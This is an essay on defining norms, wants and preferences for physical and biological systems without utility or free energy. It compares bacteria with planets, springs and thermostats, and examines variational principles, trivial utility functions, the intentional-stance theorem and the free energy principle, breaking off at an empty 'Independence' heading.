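# Defining what a system wants, prefers or should do without utility or free energy

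## What the question is and the words it needs

Biologists describe living things as succeeding or failing, but astronomers don't describe planets that way. A bacterium such as *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs broken by random tumbles. It tumbles less while the sugar around it is getting richer, so on the whole it drifts towards food. If it ends up somewhere barren, it has failed to reach the sugar. A planet also follows a path that depends on its surroundings, and follows it far more exactly than any bacterium could. But if a planet isn't where astronomers predicted, they made the mistake, and the planet hasn't failed at anything. This contrast comes from *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013), which uses it to separate actions, which can be good or bad, from events, which merely happen. For example, running home to get out of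 a storm is an action, while being pushed down the street by a gust is an event.

The problem is to say what the bacterium has that the planet lacks. Biologists have long been uneasy about talk of purposes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) repeats the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr's reasons: such talk seems to require a special life force, causes that lie in the future, or a mind where there is none, and so seems to conflict with mechanistic explanation. Two mathematical formalisms might avoid these difficulties. Decision theorists describe agents as maximising a utility function, and some neuroscientists describe living things as minimising a free energy. Either description would provide a standard of success (more utility or less free energy), though writers disagree about whether it would also imply that planets have preferences.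 Defining the difference between the bacterium and the planet is harder without either formalism.

### Descriptions, norms and Hume's gap

A physical description of a bacterium gives its states, such as where it is, how much sugar reaches its receptors and which way its flagella turn, and the laws by which those states change. It does not include success or failure. A normative description adds what the bacterium should do, so that its behaviour can count as right or wrong, better or worse. The standard for that judgement is a norm.

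A norm in this sense is not an average. Barandiaran and Egbert take this point from Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher of medicine, who refused to define disease as distance from the population mean. If a parasite weakened nine in ten hearts in a herd of deer, a weak heart would be typical but still failing. A biological norm is also not a moral one. A tapeworm that keeps its grip on the gut wall is doing what a tapeworm should, but nobody is morally obliged to help it.

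Such norms are hard to define because of the gap between statements about what is and statements about what ought to be, which David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century. As Barandiaran and Egbert put it, no number of statements that something operates in a certain way can justify the conclusion that it has to operate that way. Even if we had a record of every molecule in the bacterium and knew exactly where it went, we still couldn't tell from that record whether going there was a mistake.

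Barandiaran and Egbert credit Immanuel Kant with a way around the gap, which is to look for norms in the conditions that make a thing possible. For example, if everybody lied all the time, communication in language could not exist, so truthfulness is a condition of such communication. By the same reasoning, a bacterium must feed because otherwise it would soon cease to exist. This approach is promising but incomplete, because "it must feed if it is to go on existing" is a conditional, and conditionals also hold for planets. A planet must stay below a certain speed if it is to remain bound to its star. Anyone who takes Kant's approach must therefore explain why continued existence is a standard for the bacterium when staying in orbit is not one for the planet.

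A definition can avoid deducing an "ought" from an "is" by proposing that, for certain systems, "should" refers to some physical fact, such as a fact about their ancestry or chemistry. Naturalists about biological purpose mostly take this approach. They look for facts about organisms that would make a claim about purpose true and that can be stated without mentioning minds. A version of Hume's difficulty remains, because the proposer has to show why "should" refers to this physical fact rather than one of the many others.

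### Should, wants and prefers

"It should do X", "it wants X" and "it prefers X to Y" are different claims, but people often confuse them when they argue about goal-directed systems.

A heart should pump blood, though nobody thinks it wants to. A heart with a hole in the wall between its chambers may circulate too little blood to keep the animal alive. On most accounts that heart is malfunctioning, although the philosopher Robert Cummins would say only that it lacks the function of circulating blood. Usefulness alone does not create a "should". Noses hold up glasses, but a nose too flat to hold them up is not a defective nose.

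Wanting something requires more than having a function. According to the most widely held theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), an organism's desire for something is a disposition to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring that thing about. Without the condition about belief, a woman who tends to stutter would count as wanting to stutter, because she is disposed to act in a way that produces it. Rival theories tie wanting to pleasure, to how good a thing appears, or to what an animal learns from reward. All these theories attribute wants only to creatures with at least some psychology, so the heart, which has a function but no psychology, does not qualify.

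A creature can also want something that, biologically, it should avoid. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, produced this in rats. They made neurons in the central amygdala, a brain region involved in motivation, responsive to light, and used a laser to stimulate them whenever a rat came within two centimetres of an electrified rod. Control rats touched the rod a few times, defensively kicked bedding at it, and then kept away, averaging fewer than two shocks a day over three days. Stimulated rats averaged about fourteen. When the experimenters put a barrier in front of the rod, these rats climbed over it and were shocked ten to twelve times in a twenty-minute session, compared with between one and two times for the controls.

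About four in ten of the rats would not work for the laser light alone, yet they took nearly as many shocks as the others, which is some evidence that the rats weren't just putting up with the rod to get the laser. But the attraction mostly collapsed on the day the experimenters left the laser off, so it was hardly a settled taste for the rod. Nguyen and Berridge keep "wanting" in quotation marks and distinguish it from liking, but overcoming obstacles to reach a thing and seeking out the cues that go with it are ordinary signs of wanting it. An earlier experiment by Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, fits this reading. Rats pursued only sucrose, only cocaine, or the painful rod, depending on what the researchers paired with the stimulation.

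Preference is comparative. It ranks one option above another for a particular system, whereas "good" and "desired" apply to a single thing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) points out. So a person who must break either a finger or a leg will prefer to break the finger but want neither injury. A person can also want two things without having a preference between them. The entry imagines someone who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. She presumably wants both to survive but has no ranking of the two losses.

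"Goal" is the loosest word of the group. It means a state, or set of states, that people describe a system's behaviour as directed towards, whether or not the system wants that state or ought to reach it. A guided missile has a goal in this sense.

### Utility, and three things called minimisation

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the system's choices come out as choices of the highest expected number. Suppose a rat can get either water or nothing. Let u(water) = 1 and u(nothing) = 0. The left lever delivers water eight times in ten and the right lever three times in ten. Expected utility weights each outcome's number by its probability:

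left: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

right: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3

Saying that the rat maximises expected utility means saying that it presses the left lever. Utilities of 7 and 2 would lead to the same choice, with expected utilities of 6.0 for the left lever and 3.5 for the right, because with only two outcomes all that matters is which one gets the larger number. With three or more outcomes, the spacing between the numbers also matters because it determines which gambles the rat accepts.

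These numbers do not measure pleasure. Economists once used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure and derived preferences from it. Now they start with the preferences and construct numbers to fit them. This works only if the ranking covers every pair of options, which rules out the person with the pyramids and the panda, and is transitive, so that anyone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water also ranks tea above water.

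Minimisation needs more care, because three unrelated quantities turn up under that heading.

In mechanics the quantity is the action:

A = ∫ L(x, ẋ) dt, taken from time t₁ to time t₂

Here x is the position of a body, ẋ is its velocity, and L is the Lagrangian, which for a simple body is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy. Of all the paths from the starting point to the end point in the given time, the body takes one for which A is stationary, meaning that a slight change of path leaves A unchanged to a first approximation. This is a variational principle, and *Gravitation* (2019) shows that it is equivalent to Newton's second law. The old name, "least action", is misleading because a stationary value is often a minimum but need not be, just as the ground is level at the top of a hill as well as at the bottom of a valley. *The principle of stationary action in the calculus of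 variations* (2012) notes that the actual path of an oscillating body, such as a marble rolling back and forth in a bowl without friction, minimises the action only over a limited time. *Between Laws and Models* quotes the mathematician William Rowan Hamilton, who complained in 1833 that the quantity supposedly economised is "in fact often lavishly expended".

Thermodynamic free energy, in the form named after Hermann von Helmholtz, is

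F = U − TS

where U is the internal energy of a system, T its absolute temperature and S its entropy, roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are open to it. In a system with fixed temperature and volume, F falls until the system reaches equilibrium. When a drop of ink spreads through still water, U hardly changes while S rises, so F goes down.

Variational free energy belongs to statistics. It needs an observation o, some hidden states s that might have caused it, a model p(s, o) that gives the probability of each cause together with the observation, and a guess q(s) that spreads probability over the causes:

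V = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s, o)], summed over all s

V can never be less than −ln p(o), the "surprise", which is large when the model makes the observation improbable. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) explains that V can stand in for the surprise, which is often too hard to compute. For example, suppose a model gives probability 0.3 to "rain and a wet street" and 0.1 to "burst pipe and a wet street", with no other cause possible. The wet street then has probability 0.4 and a surprise of about 0.92. An even guess between rain and pipe gives V ≈ 1.06. Changing the guess to 75 per cent rain, as the model implies, lowers V to its minimum of about 0.92.

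The two free energies share a name because their formulas have the same form. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) rewrites V as an average "energy", −ln p(s, o), minus the entropy of the guess. This "energy" is the negative logarithm of a probability and need not involve heat or work. *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) calls the thermodynamic formalism an analogy for the constraints on neurons, but also relates the entropy term to metabolic energy use. The distinction matters because V is the free energy in the free energy principle. That principle is the best-known part of active inference, a programme that aims to unify explanations across biology and cognitive science. Mann, Pain and Kirchhoff (2022) write in *Free energy* that the programme has inspired equal excitement and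 confusion.

### The standard cases

Any proposed definition has to be tested on particular systems, and six are enough to separate most of the candidates. One is the planet, which obeys its laws and cannot fail. Another is the rat that craves the rod. It works hard to reach the rod and is worse off when it does.

A marble in a bowl is a harder case than the planet because it looks as if it had a goal. If you push it up the side, it rolls back, and wherever on the rim you release it, friction brings it to rest at the same lowest point. But gravity and the shape of the bowl explain all of this, and few people would say the marble is trying to reach the bottom.

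A thermostat also returns to one state after a disturbance, but it does so by measuring the temperature and switching the heating on or off. In 1943 Norbert Wiener and two colleagues argued that goal-directed behaviour, in animals and machines alike, meant nothing more than "purpose controlled by feed-back", and by that standard the thermostat has a goal. Its norm, however, comes from whoever set it to twenty degrees. Barandiaran and Egbert call norms of this kind derived, and observe that the same artefact can be broken for one purpose and fine for another.

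Nobody sets a goal for a candle flame, but the flame helps maintain the conditions it needs to burn. Its heat melts the wax and draws in fresh air, both of which feed it. Nahas and Sachs, in *What's at Stake in the Debate over Naturalizing Teleology?* (2023), group flames with whirlpools as systems that appear to maintain themselves. They also report the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's reply that such systems have no real goals, because the surrounding conditions produce them and they do no work of their own to keep themselves going.

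The simple cell is a version of the bacterium simplified enough for calculation. Barandiaran and Egbert model its metabolism with two quantities, the concentration of food and the concentration of a group of chemicals that make more of themselves out of food and steadily decay. With enough of both, the cell keeps itself going, and with too little it dies. In some states in between, it is still alive but will die unless more food arrives. A marble cannot be in this kind of danger, but it is much less clear whether a flame can.

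## Why minimising or maximising something does not show what a system wants

A planet's path makes the action stationary, so it is the solution to an optimisation problem. People have long been tempted to see purposes in lifeless things because of facts like this. According to Helrich's *Is There a Basis for Teleology in Physics?*, the development of the first variational principle had distinct teleological implications.

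*Gwern is Wrong About Variational Principles* (2025) quotes the essayist Gwern as writing that "the river tries to find the optimal path", meaning the path that minimises its gravitational or free energy. Gwern thinks it a mistake to say that a river-spirit wants to rejoin the ocean, but defends "tries" because that description predicts well and is mathematically equivalent to following the water atom by atom. The post disputes the mathematics, arguing that variational techniques only partly apply to the systems it discusses. Helrich makes a related point, that thermodynamics has no variational principle because its processes run only one way in time. Even if Gwern were right about the equivalence, both descriptions would give the same predictions, so the success of those predictions couldn't be evidence that the river is trying to do anything.

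### The planet that might want to be a whale

In a 2009 online discussion about designing agents that use the concepts "could" and "should", one participant saw no reason not to count a planet as such an agent. On this view, a planet "should" change its velocity as the law of gravitation requires, and it "could" have gone elsewhere if the other bodies had had different masses. The participant argued that people obey physical laws as strictly as planets do, so any "should" that applies to people ought to apply to planets too. Someone replied that an agent evaluates several possible outputs and picks the one that best satisfies its preferences, whereas a planet does no such computation. This did not persuade the first participant, because the laws of physics also specify what would happen under other conditions.

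Another objection was that, on this account, a system can never err. A planet that collides with the Earth is not necessarily doing what it should by its own standard. It might want to be a whale and be unable to become one, and its motion would not reveal this. The advocate answered that becoming a whale would not minimise the planet's Gibbs free energy. The objector replied that this confuses the variational form of a physical law with a preference. The same course of events can be the extremum of many different functions under different constraints, and nothing identifies one of those functions as the system's preference. Physicists could also apply variational principles to a human body, but they would learn nothing about the person's preferences.

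The advocate later denied having offered free energy as a theory of "should", and conceded that there was no evidence against the planet's wanting the impossible. But the objector had not fully won the argument. Another participant noticed that the advocate was asking for a definition of "should" on which planets don't want to follow their physics, and that saying they don't is not a definition. The objection shows that we can't infer a preference from the fact that a system minimises or maximises something, though it leaves open what else we could infer one from.

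Gibbs free energy was a poor example in any case. It is the counterpart of Helmholtz's F for a system at fixed temperature and pressure, and it falls as, for example, a chemical reaction in an open beaker approaches equilibrium. An orbiting planet isn't approaching equilibrium. It doesn't minimise its gravitational energy either, or it would fall into its star. On an elliptical orbit, it repeatedly moves closer to the star and then away again.

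### What the action would have a spring prefer

The action is a better candidate, because it does govern orbits. A mass on a spring is easier to calculate with, and shows what happens if we treat the action as a purpose. If the mass is m, the stiffness of the spring is k and the displacement is x, the Lagrangian is

L = ½mẋ² − ½kx²

Let x(t) be the actual motion from time 0 to time T, and compare it with a neighbouring path x(t) + η(t), where η is zero at both ends. Because the actual motion obeys Newton's law, the terms proportional to η cancel, which leaves

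A[x + η] − A[x] = ∫ (½mη̇² − ½kη²) dt

Now let the deviation be a sine wave with n humps, η = c sin(nπt/T). Doing the integral gives

change in A = (mc²T/4) × [(nπ/T)² − ω²], where ω = √(k/m)

Every permitted deviation is a sum of such waves, and their contributions add. So the actual path has the least action only if the bracket is positive even for a single hump, which requires T to be less than π/ω, half the mass's period of oscillation. Over any longer time, a slow deviation lowers the action while a fast one raises it, so the actual path is a saddle point.

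For example, if the full period is two seconds, then ω = π. Over half a second, the bracket for one hump is 4π² − π² = 3π², so deviating raises the action. Over a second and a half, it is about −0.56π² for one hump and +0.78π² for two, so the first deviation lowers the action and the second raises it. Nothing in the spring changes after one second, and the person doing the calculation chooses the interval. Yet someone who thought the spring wanted the least action would have to say that it gets what it wants over short intervals but not over longer ones, where other paths have less action.

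Other quantities single out the same motion. One of them is

R = ∫ (mẍ + kx)² dt

R is zero for any path that obeys Newton's law for the spring and positive for every other path, so the actual motion minimises R over any length of time. Over a second and a half, A is lower for the one-hump deviation than for the actual path, while R is higher. The spring's motion can be derived from either quantity, but the two rank the alternatives differently, and a preference is a ranking of alternatives. If the spring had a preference, we couldn't tell from its motion which ranking was right.

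R is contrived, and physicists have good reasons to use A instead. But those reasons concern what makes a good theory of springs, and it would take a further argument to show that the more natural quantity in physics also describes what the spring wants. R also shows how little minimisation requires, because any system that follows an equation of motion minimises the quantity you get by subtracting one side of the equation from the other, squaring the difference and adding it up over time.

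### A utility function for any behaviour

The same can be done with utility. If a system's actions depend in a fixed way on what has happened to it so far, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the system acts exactly as it in fact would, and 0 to every other history. The system's expected utility is then 1, the highest possible. Any behaviour that differs from the system's in circumstances with some chance of arising has an expected utility below 1, so the system's behaviour is uniquely optimal, whatever it does.

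Suppose an electrician wires a thermostat backwards, so that it turns the heating on in a warm room and off in a cold one. The owner has good reason to complain. But the construction gives the value 1 to "on when warm, off when cold", so by that standard the thermostat works perfectly. If the electrician corrects the wiring, the construction supplies a new utility function, and by that standard the thermostat again works perfectly. Both utility functions are trivial attributions, meaning goals or preferences that fit a system only because they restate what the system does. No system can fall short of a standard made this way, so it cannot serve as a norm.

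Whether utility theory rules anything out depends on which differences between outcomes we allow to matter. Suppose a rat picks water over juice, juice over milk, and milk over water. If only the drink matters, no utility function fits these choices, because water would need a higher number than itself. Economists would therefore object that real utility functions are more restrictive, since experiments can refute the hypothesis that the rat maximises a utility function over drinks. But if we count "water when the alternative was juice" and "water when the alternative was milk" as different outcomes, we can assign numbers that fit. We usually decide which differences matter from what we already know about rats, who presumably care about the drink and not about what else was on offer.

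### Which behaviours a goal can pick out

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) turned the trivial construction into a theorem. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of explaining a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. They ask when a system's behaviour is consistent with being treated this way, and leave open whether "true" agents must meet further conditions. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

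A transducer, as the term is used here, describes a system by its inputs and outputs. Given a finite set of possible inputs I and a finite set of possible outputs O, a transducer is a pair (p, t). p gives the probability of each output at the present step, and t takes the output that occurred and the input that arrived and returns a new transducer for the next step. The definition refers to itself and has no base case, which is legitimate for processes that run forever. It leaves out internal machinery, so two devices that work differently inside but respond in the same way are the same transducer. When the inputs are sensor readings and the outputs are actions, the transducer is the system's policy.

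A teleo-environment is a second transducer connected to the first. It takes in actions and outputs sensor readings. At each step it also outputs a signal, which the system cannot see, indicating success or no success. A policy is optimal for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success. The teleo-environment represents both what the system supposedly believes about its surroundings and what it is supposedly trying to do. It need not resemble the system's real surroundings.

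The theorem is that a policy is uniquely optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that none of its actions are random.

A policy that randomises can't be the only best policy, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies and its chance of success is the average of theirs. If turning left succeeds six times in ten and turning right four times in ten, tossing a fair coin succeeds five times in ten, which is worse than always turning left. The coin can tie for best only if left and right are equally good, and then always turning left is just as good. Any deterministic policy, however, is the only best policy in some teleo-environment, such as one where the first departure from it removes any further chance of success. For example, the sensor readings could be random, and each step could bring success with probability one half for as long as the system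 has followed the policy. A system that always follows the policy is then certain to succeed eventually. One that might depart from it could do so before it has succeeded, so its chance of success is lower.

A stone that responds to every input by staying put has a deterministic policy, and so does the thermostat, whichever way it is wired. Even a system that behaves randomly is optimal for some teleo-environment, such as one in which success is equally likely whatever the system does, though every other policy is optimal there too.

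McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because no special feature of behaviour distinguishes agents from other deterministic systems if all goals and beliefs are allowed. The theorem doesn't rule out inferring goals from behaviour, as researchers do in inverse reinforcement learning, where they work out the reward that an agent is pursuing from how it acts. But they generally assume that they know the environment, and even then, as McGregor and colleagues note, the data famously leave the answer open. The theorem removes the assumption about the environment and shows how much these inferences depend on it.

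One problem is that different combinations of goals and beliefs can produce the same behaviour. A bacterium that swims up a sugar gradient might want sugar, or it might want to avoid an acid that it believes lies in the other direction. The classical theorems of utility theory avoid this problem by starting from a given ranking of options. The numbers they produce are then unique up to simple changes of scale, like the change from 1 and 0 to 7 and 2 in the earlier example of the rat and its levers. Teleo-environments that fit the same policy can differ far more than that.

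Rational updating on evidence does not justify such attributions either, because in this framework even a stone's supposed beliefs update rationally. If a policy is optimal for a teleo-environment, then after any step the rest of the policy is optimal for an updated teleo-environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, with the added assumption that success has not yet occurred.

McGregor and colleagues illustrate the addition with a system that either succeeds at the first step and enters environment X, or fails and enters environment Y. The system can't tell the two apart. In X, action A would bring another success, and in Y, action B would bring the first one. Even if it enters X nine times in ten, the system should choose B, because it has something left to gain only in Y. To an observer, it acts as if it were sure of being in Y. McGregor and colleagues call this kind of updating value-laden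 filtering. The result doesn't distinguish agents from stones, because it holds for every policy that is optimal in this unrestricted sense.

A goal can pick out a random behaviour when the competing policies have limited abilities. Imagine a driver who must leave the motorway at the second exit but can't remember whether she has already passed one. She takes the first exit if she always leaves, and misses both if she never does. If she drives on with probability q each time, she takes the second exit with probability q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of one quarter at q = ½. Among drivers with no memory, tossing a coin at each exit is therefore the only best policy. The companion paper has a version of this case, in which the attributed beliefs no longer update by value-laden filtering. Limits on memory or computation thus narrow down which attributions make sense. McGregor and colleagues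 suspect that such limits may offer an answer to the problem of trivial goals, but say they have only started to work on it.

They acknowledge that their framework gives no way to tell which attributions are better or more natural, although Dennett thought that the intentional stance is much more useful for some systems than for others. They doubt that it is often informative to suppose that an agent believes it will fail unless it acts exactly as it does. They also acknowledge that the framework does not represent the form in which a system holds a belief. It therefore cannot distinguish the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits from the belief that seven squared is 49, even though someone can hold the first and have no opinion on the second. They count it as a strength that many attributions fit one system, because they regard the intentional stance as an observer's choice, but this is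 a serious limitation for someone who wants to know whether a bacterium has failed.

### Preferences as the states a system usually occupies

McGregor and colleagues contrast their approach with the free energy principle. Proponents of that principle tend to look for a single privileged belief state for each system, tied to the surroundings where it is typically found. If that also gave each system a single ranking of states, it would overcome the objection that too many rankings fit each system.

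The ranking comes from p(x), the share of its time that a system spends in state x over a long period. The state's surprise, or surprisal, is −ln p(x). *The utilitarian brain* (Hemmatian, Varshney and colleagues, 2023) quotes Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who originated the free energy principle, as writing in 2010 that "value is inversely proportional to surprise". On this view, the more valuable a state is to a type of organism, the more likely the organism is to be in it. Goals are states that the organism expects to occupy, and natural selection explains how it came to expect the useful ones.

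Nave (2022), in *Every body’s gotta eat*, a doctoral thesis on the principle, sets out the dynamics behind this. For a system whose long-run frequencies are stable, one can write the change in its state as

ẋ = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(x) + ω

where ℑ(x) is the surprisal and ∇ℑ is the direction in which it rises most steeply. The Γ term carries the system towards less surprising states, the Q term carries it around among equally surprising ones, and ω is random noise. A body that cools when it is too hot and warms when it is too cold fits the Γ term, and its daily cycle of temperature fits the Q term.

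A marble in a gently shaken bowl of syrup also fits. Near the bottom, it drifts with velocity −κx, where x is its displacement from the lowest point, while the shaking scatters it with strength D. In the long run, p(x) is proportional to exp(−κx²/2D), so the surprisal is κx²/2D plus a constant, and its slope is κx/D. Multiplying that slope by −D gives −κx, the marble's drift. The marble therefore moves down its own surprisal, and by the frequency rule it prefers the bottom of the bowl because, as before, we worked out the ranking from where it goes.

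For creatures that do have preferences, the rule can give the wrong ones. Consider a patient who is in pain 90 per cent of the time:

surprisal of pain: −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 nats

surprisal of relief: −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.303 nats

Suppose a patient is in pain 90 per cent of the time. If less surprising states are more valuable to her, she prefers pain. Suppose a treatment then cuts the pain to 10 per cent of the time. Relief is now the less surprising state, so she prefers relief, and we couldn't say that the treatment gave her what she had wanted all along. Her average surprisal is no better as a measure of how she is doing. It is about 0.325 nats both before and after the treatment (a nat is the unit of surprisal when the logarithm is natural), and it peaks at 0.693 nats when she is in pain half the time.

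The opposite error is possible with the rats that craved the electrified rod. They presumably spent most of each session not touching it, so contact with the rod was an unusual state. If we judged what they wanted by how they spent their time, we would conclude that they did not want contact, even though their effort indicates that they did.

Canguilhem's objection to averages applies again if the relevant frequencies are those of human beings in general rather than those of one patient. A defender could choose these frequencies because Friston's statement is about the phenotype, meaning the type of organism, and most people are not in pain most of the time. But the norm would then be a population average, and in the herd of deer with the parasite, a weak heart would be the least surprising kind.

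### What the critics add

Hemmatian and colleagues argue that human decisions often don't match what people expect to happen. People have died for political causes when they knew that the chance of success was close to zero. Medical laboratories design cancer tests to avoid missing a tumour, even if this causes more false alarms, although most samples in routine screening contain no tumour. The screening example is weaker, because an early death from cancer is also improbable, and a defender could say that the laboratory is avoiding that improbable state. The political example is harder to answer in this way, because people who fight for a hopeless cause want an outcome that they do not expect.

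Their restaurant example shows that minimising error and minimising uncertainty can lead to different choices. Someone can go back to a familiar restaurant with decent food or try a new one that is equally likely to be terrible or great. Going to the new one would reduce her uncertainty about it, but going to the old one avoids the prediction error of an unexpectedly bad meal. One could settle the matter by saying that she expects to have eaten good food, but then the choice depends on what counts as "good". Hemmatian and colleagues add that if "expecting" a state can mean wanting it, whether or not one thinks it likely, the principle becomes almost impossible to test as an account of decisions.

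They propose bringing utility back with a formula that adds the expected gain in utility to a penalty for prediction error. Experimenters would estimate the weight of each term. The formula may well predict human choices better, but it doesn't define preference, because it takes the utilities as given, and the trivial construction shows that utilities are easy to obtain.

Nave's criticism is more fundamental, because it concerns the principle's account of living things in general. She writes that it is true but pointless to say that an organism avoids states in which it doesn't exist. The more substantial claim is that organisms keep returning to a small set of states. But organisms grow and undergo metamorphosis, so their habits need not stay fixed, and pendulums also return to a small set of states. She concludes that the principle's defenders must either treat goals as a convenient way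 of talking or accept a "mathematically-motivated animism" on which pendulums really have goals.

Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025), in *What Drives the Brain?*, discuss an apparent counterexample to the free energy principle. The brain is supposed to keep its entropy down, but psychedelic drugs increase the entropy of brain activity, apparently with some therapeutic benefit. Friston and the psychedelics researcher Robin Carhart-Harris accept that the drugs appear to breach the principle temporarily, but argue that free energy still falls at a higher level, as the brain revises its models and becomes less uncertain in the longer run. They explain curiosity in the same way. The case is hardly a refutation, since disorderly brain activity is not obviously the same as an organism being in improbable states. However, if a rise in entropy at one level can always be counted as a fall at another,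 we learn little about what the brain is for from the fact that it fits the principle.

### How defenders reply

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2025), in *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, accept one of Nave's two options. They write that an object that conforms to the free energy principle need not literally perform inference, and that describing it as doing so is "a useful explanatory fiction". Scientists can model the object as if it were estimating the state of its surroundings, much as they can model a ball's trajectory without supposing that the ball calculates it. They also grant that the step from surprisal to free energy is "seemingly vacuous", because near the system's most probable state the two give the same equation of motion. They think the step is useful because it makes difficult systems easier to model and interpret.

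This is a good answer to the charge that the principle implies that pendulums think. Ramstead and colleagues give it about inference, not preference, but it is hard to see why a system's preferences should be more literal than the inferences that go with them. If both are fictions, the principle can be useful for both bacteria and planets, but it won't explain why only the bacterium can fail.

Nave describes another reply, in which Friston, Wanja Wiese and Allan Hobson appeal to the system's complexity. They suggest that simple things may merely behave as if they were inferring, while genuine agents minimise free energy with respect to future and merely possible events. This does distinguish people from pendulums, but it relies on complexity to do so, when minimisation was supposed to be enough. It also makes the difference one of degree, which Nave thinks doesn't help anyone who believes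 that living things really have purposes and pendulums don't.

The best reply to the example of the patient is to specify her preferences separately instead of inferring them from her past. Some models in this tradition do this with a prior preference distribution, a set of probabilities that the modeller chooses to represent what the agent favours. Hemmatian and colleagues exempt such models from their criticism because these models don't reduce preference to prediction. A modeller could give relief a probability of 0.95 and pain 0.05, however much pain the patient has had. Relief then has the lower surprisal, so the model recommends the treatment.

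But this is a utility function in another notation. Given utilities u(o) for a finite list of outcomes, set

C(o) = exp(u(o)) / Σ exp(u(o′)), summed over all outcomes o′

If relief has a utility of 3 and pain 0, then the distribution C gives relief a probability of about 0.953 and pain about 0.047. Their surprisals are about 0.049 and 3.049, which differ by exactly 3, the original difference in utility. C ranks relief first because the modeller already knew that the patient wanted it, perhaps because she said so. Once we know a preference, we can write it as a utility function, a success signal or a distribution like C, and calculate what someone with that preference would do. But the same notation would fit a planet just as well. To show that a bacterium wants something, we need a fact about it that has no counterpart in the planet and that sets a standard its behaviour can fail to meet.

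## Tests that a definition has to pass

A definition should allow the bacterium to fail and should not give the planet a norm. It would pass both tests if we could find a fact to base it on that sets a standard for the bacterium and has no counterpart in the planet. The definition should also work without utility or free energy, allow for better and worse, give the same result whoever applies it, and help to explain something.

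### Possible error

A system must be able to obey every law of physics and still fail the norm. We can check this by keeping the laws fixed and trying to describe a possible course of events in which the system falls short. If there is none, the definition only restates what the system does, as the trivial utility functions do.

Looking at the signs a system responds to can help identify its mistakes. Blood needs to clot when a vessel tears, but platelets, the cell fragments that start a clot, have no receptors for the tear itself. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mistakes in action* that platelets respond to a short, repeated sequence of amino acids in collagen, a protein that injuries expose to the blood. If platelets met that sequence where there was no injury, the same chemistry would start a clot, which might block an artery. The clot would be a mistake even though it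 broke no law of physics. Clotting can also start too late, stop too early or be too weak.

A definition has to distinguish mistakes from misfortunes. *Biological Mistakes* (Oderberg, Hill and colleagues, 2026) says that if a meteorite wiped out the dinosaurs, they failed to survive but made no mistake, because nothing they did caused their extinction. It says that a hen that tries to hatch a golf ball is making a mistake, even if hens can't learn to tell golf balls from eggs. The paper defines an action as a mistake if it threatens the correct function of the system in its environment, of one of the system's parts, or of a larger whole to which the system belongs. An action threatens a function if it causes a state of affairs inconsistent with that function, or would do so if nothing intervened. Applying this definition requires knowing the correct function, but the paper leaves open where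 the standard of correctness comes from, so a complete definition has to add that.

A definition should also say whether the error is in the action or the result. *Foundations of human spatial problem solving* uses this difference to distinguish rules from goals. Someone breaks a rule by not producing the action that the stimulus calls for, but misses a goal by not bringing about the desired final state. Suppose a thermostat switches on the heating in a cold room, but the boiler is broken. The thermostat has followed its rule but missed the goal of a warm room. If the switch sticks and sunshine warms the room instead, the thermostat has broken its rule even though the room reaches the desired state.

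The test of possible error is too easy to pass on its own. Somebody could declare that planets ought to stay in orbit. If a passing star then pulled a planet away from its own star, the planet would have failed by that standard without breaking any law of physics.

### Exclusion

The next test is whether the definition avoids giving norms to the planet or the rock. We have to apply it to lifeless things as generously as to living ones. If a bacterium's goal can be any state it tends to approach, so can a marble's. *Irruption Theory* gives the example of a river that runs out of water. It makes no sense to say that the river failed, but an animal that can't satisfy its need for water has failed, and its body starts to work badly. A definition fails the test if it counts the dry river as a failure. It also fails if it excludes the river only by adding "living things only", because the difference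 between living and lifeless things is what we wanted to understand.

Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, credit a system with some intelligence only if it has at least persistence (it keeps working towards a goal despite difficulties) and plasticity (it can reach the goal from different starting points). They say that a thermostat has both, and that a chunk of granite or a diamond has neither. Granite is easy to exclude because it just sits there. The marble in the bowl is a better test because it seems to have both properties.

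Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give another hard case in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, where they discuss a measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues. On this measure, a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it optimises some utility function. A system that can't affect that function's value scores zero, so a stone that supposedly wants cheese isn't goal-directed. The hard case is a mouse near a black hole that will end up in it whichever way the mouse moves. Rajcic and Søgaard think that whether the mouse affects the outcome depends on how we model its choices. Anyone testing a definition should try cases like this, where the system reaches the same end whatever it does.

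Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, suggest a thought experiment for identifying which biological things are candidates for having goals. A thing is a candidate if it could maintain itself and reproduce for a time after being placed at random in its normal environment. Most whole organisms could, and so could a hive of bees. A heart could not, because it would need a surgeon to connect it to the right vessels. A gene moved out of the cell's nucleus could not either, because it would have no machinery to copy it. Bourrat and Barron apply this test only to biological systems. If applied more widely, it would need another condition to exclude fire, because a flame placed at random in a dry field keeps itself going and starts other flames.

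### Independence

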